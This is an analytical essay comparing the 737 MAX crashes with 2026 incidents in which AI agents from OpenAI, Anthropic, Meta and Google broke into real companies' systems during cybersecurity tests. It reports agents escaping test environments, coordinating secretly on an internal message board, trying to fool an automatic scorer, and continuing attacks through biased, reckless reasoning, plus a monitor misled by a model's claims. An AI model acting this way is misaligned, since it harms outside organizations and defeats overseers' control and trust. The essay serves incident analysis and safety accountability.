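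The aviation industry survived the two MAX crashes and learned enough from them to correct the aircraft. The second crash was easy to connect with the first because both involved the same aircraft model and software. An AI company may have replaced its model several times between two incidents, so the second could look unrelated to the first. Barkett and colleagues fear a first failure so large that nobody could recover from it or work out what had happened.

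Scale could also make the cause of an AI failure easier to identify. False MCAS activations were rare even across the whole fleet, so the evidence built up slowly. A chatbot with millions of users would repeat a common fault within hours, and no one could blame the users for long. The comparison with the MAX therefore works best for rare AI failures, which may not recur for months.

### One famous case gives no rate

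The MAX is famous because there was a second crash. If the November directive had worked, Lion Air 610 would probably be remembered as a maintenance accident, and nobody would use it to argue about AI. A case chosen because a warning failed can't show how often warnings fail. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this about all three disasters they study, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They say the cases establish how the dynamics work, "not how often they end in failure".

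Their other two cases count against the idea that a first accident gets blamed on the nearest person. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators facing contradictory readings misunderstood what the reactor was doing. It would have been easy to blame the operators, but within about seven months a presidential commission attributed the accident to how the regulator and the whole nuclear industry approached safety. Challenger was the first shuttle lost in flight, and investigators traced its loss to the design of a joint in the booster rockets the same year. In both cases, though, people had missed earlier warnings, so the correct diagnosis was prompt only when measured from the disaster.

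At least one AI developer has quickly looked to its own design to explain a failure. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. As Ezell and colleagues recount, the company suggested that several changes to its training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI offered this only as a hypothesis, since the cause was not obvious even to the company, but it did not blame users' questions for the problem.

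This was a much easier case than the MAX. Users could see the flattery in ordinary conversations, so the company didn't have to argue from a single event, and an earlier version of the model already existed. No human safeguard made it look reasonable to leave the fault in place. The MCAS fault was rare, grounding the aircraft was very expensive, and pilots seemed able to handle the fault. The argument from the MAX applies best to an AI failure with those three features.

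Finding a design fault quickly doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. The broken AOA DISAGREE alert was clearly a design fault, since no pilot or mechanic was involved, but Boeing still put off the repair for years.

A better estimate of how often warnings fail would include the ones that worked, and aviation probably has the records for this. Researchers could take every emergency directive in which the FAA relied on pilots to handle a known defect until the manufacturer fixed it, and count how many were followed by a crash from that defect before the fix. If the MAX directive was one of very few, the FAA's decision would look more like a bad exception to a sound practice. The result would still not transfer directly to AI, where the people acting as the safeguard usually have far less training than airline pilots.

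## How AI incidents have been attributed so far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. These break-ins all happened during cybersecurity tests, in which developers switch off some of a model's safeguards and measure how well it can attack computers. No customer was using the models, so the developers could blame the test setup, the people running the test, or the model, but not a user.

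### The warnings inside OpenAI

The closest parallel to the months between the two MAX crashes took place inside OpenAI, before the public knew of any problem. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the dates. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal service meant for something else. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed both kinds of activity at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and the on-call responders advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run.

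On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service out. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again by another route, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI treated the July outage as a security hole and fixed it as one. The leaders handling the response did not know that agents were cooperating through a message board, or did not grasp why it mattered. If they had seen the agents' behavior as the fault, closing one route would have looked like a weak remedy, because the same agents would probably look for another. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA also took a measure they considered sufficient and kept the aircraft flying. The comparison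 is a little harsh on OpenAI, because its staff are not known to have seen any warning by 7 July as clear as a crashed aircraft.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the report as an admission that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have".

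Barkett and colleagues cite the incident when arguing that AI companies mistake a clean record for proof of safety. The incident better supports their point about the division of labor, because one team had seen the message board in late May, but the people running the July response didn't know what it meant.

### How OpenAI's explanation changed

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised a separate alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two the next day and said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible.

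In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said they had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions. It called its test environment "highly isolated" and said it had deliberately left some safeguards off. By late August it was much more critical of itself, faulting its monitoring and its slow response to the early signs. It also named four patterns of misaligned behavior: cheating, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on other agents' goals. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported this as a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI ended up blaming the model, the setup and its staff's procedures.

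OpenAI had also invited outsiders to study the agents. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

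In July, OpenAI and Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues disagreed, concluding that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers but wrongly expected the scorer to reject them as cheating. The motive affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better might have been enough if the agents had only wanted answers, but if they were trying to fool the scorer, OpenAI also had to change what its models do when they cannot complete a task honestly.

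The test deserves part of the blame. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. These tasks made cheating much more likely, but they did not force every agent to attack another company. Some agents read about the attack on the board, called it unethical in their reasoning and stayed out.

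### Anthropic's two explanations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next. On 27 July it notified its testing partner, Irregular, and began contacting the three affected organizations. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Without OpenAI's announcement, these break-ins might never have been discovered.

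Anthropic published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. In each incident, a version of Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed gave it access, and it attacked real organizations. In what Anthropic then considered the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems.

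Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic reasoned that Claude had "arguably reasonably" mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation. But it also criticized Opus 4.7 for continuing after recognizing that its target was real, and Mythos 5 for going to lengths that Anthropic considered wrong regardless of what the model believed.

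Six weeks later, on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the main judgment. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's written reasoning. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for recklessness, meaning that they were willing to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

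The new account rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and edited the evidence the models saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, and attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

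The third model, an internal research version, stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. In July Anthropic cited this as one reason for "cautious optimism". When researchers reran the episode, the model kept attacking in most of the runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Boeing had made a similar mistake when it treated an earlier Lion Air crew's safe landing as evidence that pilots could handle the fault.

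Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

First explanations can persist after the evidence stops supporting them. On 1 September, eight days before Anthropic's revision, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributed the models' malfunction to misconfiguration. The entry evidently drew on the public account of the time.

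### Four developers and one testing company

Meta said much less. On 5 August it confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Mann had already reported the hack in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the company's internal systems. Meta's spokesperson attributed the event to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted on the blog of software developer Willison (2026). Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement very brief and vague.

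Of the four developers, Meta responded most like Boeing, whose November 2018 statement focused on Lion Air's maintenance. Meta named a fault at its testing partner, and that fault was probably real. Anthropic had used the same partner and also named it, but wrote that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran (Willison, 2026). The other three developers had spoken well before then. OpenAI also had a smaller incident with Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face one, and it too used the word "misconfiguration" (Willison, 2026).

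In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular said that its engineers had invented a company name for one exercise without realizing that it matched a real website, and that the exercise had internet access. Irregular called this lapse "human oversight", a phrase CyberScoop used in its headline, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Irregular also said that all the later disclosures stemmed from one underlying issue, which began in a single test scenario.

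That claim seems to conflict with Anthropic's first report, where the three incidents each involved a different scenario. Woodward, a critic, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The distinction matters commercially because a company that sells safety tests would prefer to have made only one mistake.

Irregular also argued that the episode revealed nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behavior, since the real website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. This is a fair point about capability, but it doesn't explain why the models attacked the site at all. Irregular wrote that the models' instructions had included the internal addresses of the intended target, while Anthropic wrote that its prompts did not state which systems were off limits. Both can be true if the instructions identified the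 target without ruling out attacks on other systems.

### The four cases beside Lion Air

The OpenAI column covers the Hugging Face incident only.

| | Lion Air 610 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 29 October 2018 | 11–13 July 2026 | From January 2026 | Date not public | May 2026 |
| When the company knew | Within days | Warning signs from late May; its own role on 20 July | 24 July 2026; the fourth incident in August | By 5 August 2026 | By September 2026 |
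| Who first named a cause | Boeing, citing KNKT's early finding | Hugging Face reported an AI agent; OpenAI identified its own models | Anthropic | The Information's sources, then Meta | Google confirmed the events; no detailed explanation known |
| What the account pointed to | A false sensor reading; later, maintenance and the crew | First the models' narrow focus on the test; later the models, the test and the company's response | First the setup; later the models as well | The setup, by another company | A test run by another company |
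| Who checked it | KNKT, with the NTSB | METR and Redwood, on the agents' behavior only | METR, under an agreement signed by September | Nobody known | Nobody known |
| What changed | Instructions to pilots; work began on new software | Model shut down, test disabled, training paused, monitoring extended | Tests halted, monitoring extended, new tests for the faults it found | Irregular disabled the faulty test | No separate changes known |
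| Whether the system stayed in use | Yes, until the second crash | The main model did not; GPT-5.6 Sol apparently did | Released models apparently did, with their usual safeguards | No withdrawal known | No withdrawal known |

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors and distinguished them from OpenAI's, in which an agent had found its own way out. The distinction is sound for how the models got connected to the internet, but it explains little about what they did once connected, which is where Anthropic later found fault.

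### Was "misconfigured" the right explanation?

Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The open connection was therefore a cause in the same sense as the bad sensor on the Lion Air jet. "Pilot error" was also an accurate explanation of that crash, but people may stop at either explanation and leave another necessary cause in place.

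One way to check is to run different models in the same setup. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with the same kind of fault, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in roughly 30 percent. This difference suggests that the configuration doesn't explain everything. The exact figures call for some caution, because the newer models misbehaved only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

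The opposite check is to remove the misconfiguration and keep the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, came close to doing this when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that the model still took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. An accidental connection can't explain those actions, which is strong evidence against the view that the setup was the whole problem. However, the institute, like Anthropic, was running the model without its cyber safeguards.

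The rarity of the incidents is weaker evidence for the milder reading than it seems. Irregular puts them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and Anthropic's first search found six among 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But many of those runs probably never put a model where its assigned target was out of reach and a real one was available. Dividing by all of them is like judging the MAX by the share of all flights that crashed. The FAA needed to know how many crews would fail once MCAS had malfunctioned. The equivalent figure here is how often a model keeps attacking once it can reach a real target. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 did so most of the time.

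Blaming misconfiguration for the AI incidents did less harm than blaming pilots for the first 737 MAX crash, mainly because Anthropic had stopped its cybersecurity tests a week before it published that explanation. The same fault therefore could not cause another break-in while people were still arguing about the cause. The released models also had safeguards that the tested models lacked, and Anthropic calculated that one set of these safeguards would have blocked all three incidents.

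The first explanation could still have led to an incomplete fix, because a company that blames only the connection would secure its networks and leave the model unchanged. After the second analysis, Anthropic added pre-release tests for biased reasoning and recklessness. It also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Anthropic's investigators had at first relied on much the same claim.

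According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that a fuller inquiry establish which safeguards were running, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people and whether it would have done worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes address its cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months, but thinks investigators could publish the basic facts sooner through a narrower inquiry.

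Some of this evidence now exists. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during one of the training runs behind its main model, and that training had rewarded them. Anthropic searched its training for a single origin of the biased reasoning and did not find one, though adding more alignment exercises reduced the problem. No comparable work is known for Meta's or Google's models. "Misconfigured" may be a complete explanation for those two companies' incidents, but nobody has shown that it is.

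### Pauses and outside investigators

OpenAI's response after 20 July was much stronger than anything Boeing or the FAA did between the crashes. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It disabled ExploitGym and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior, on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted what it described as significant cost and delay to its research.

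OpenAI's choice was easier than Boeing's in one respect, because the model it shut down was an internal prototype it had never planned to sell, whereas the MAX was already carrying passengers for dozens of airlines. The outside investigators thought GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. That model apparently remained available, since OpenAI reported no effect on its products.

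OpenAI did have better grounds for leaving that model in use than the FAA had for its 1 in 100 figure, because OpenAI had a measurement of the safeguard it was relying on and the FAA had no measurement of the one it relied on. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during the test, and found that the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. The company made this measurement itself, in one kind of test.

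The outside investigation was real but narrow. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. They took no payment except about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments.

OpenAI set the dates the reviewers could examine, a limit Fortune (2026) also noted, and could redact anything not already public. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the review excluded safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. So no independent reviewer has publicly examined why staff let the test continue on 27 June or restarted it on 7 July. Those decisions are the most similar to the FAA's.

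Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this influenced some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. KNKT had much less reason to worry, because Indonesia did not need Boeing's invitation to investigate a crash on its territory.

The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic may be improving. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. An earlier review had tighter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions,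 and METR expects different terms in future.

METR's large November 2026 report on Anthropic covered the use of AI to speed up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the inquiry into the break-ins as separate. The evidence against Anthropic's first explanation therefore still comes mostly from Anthropic's own experiments, though the company has released the Mythos 5 transcript so others can check its interpretation.
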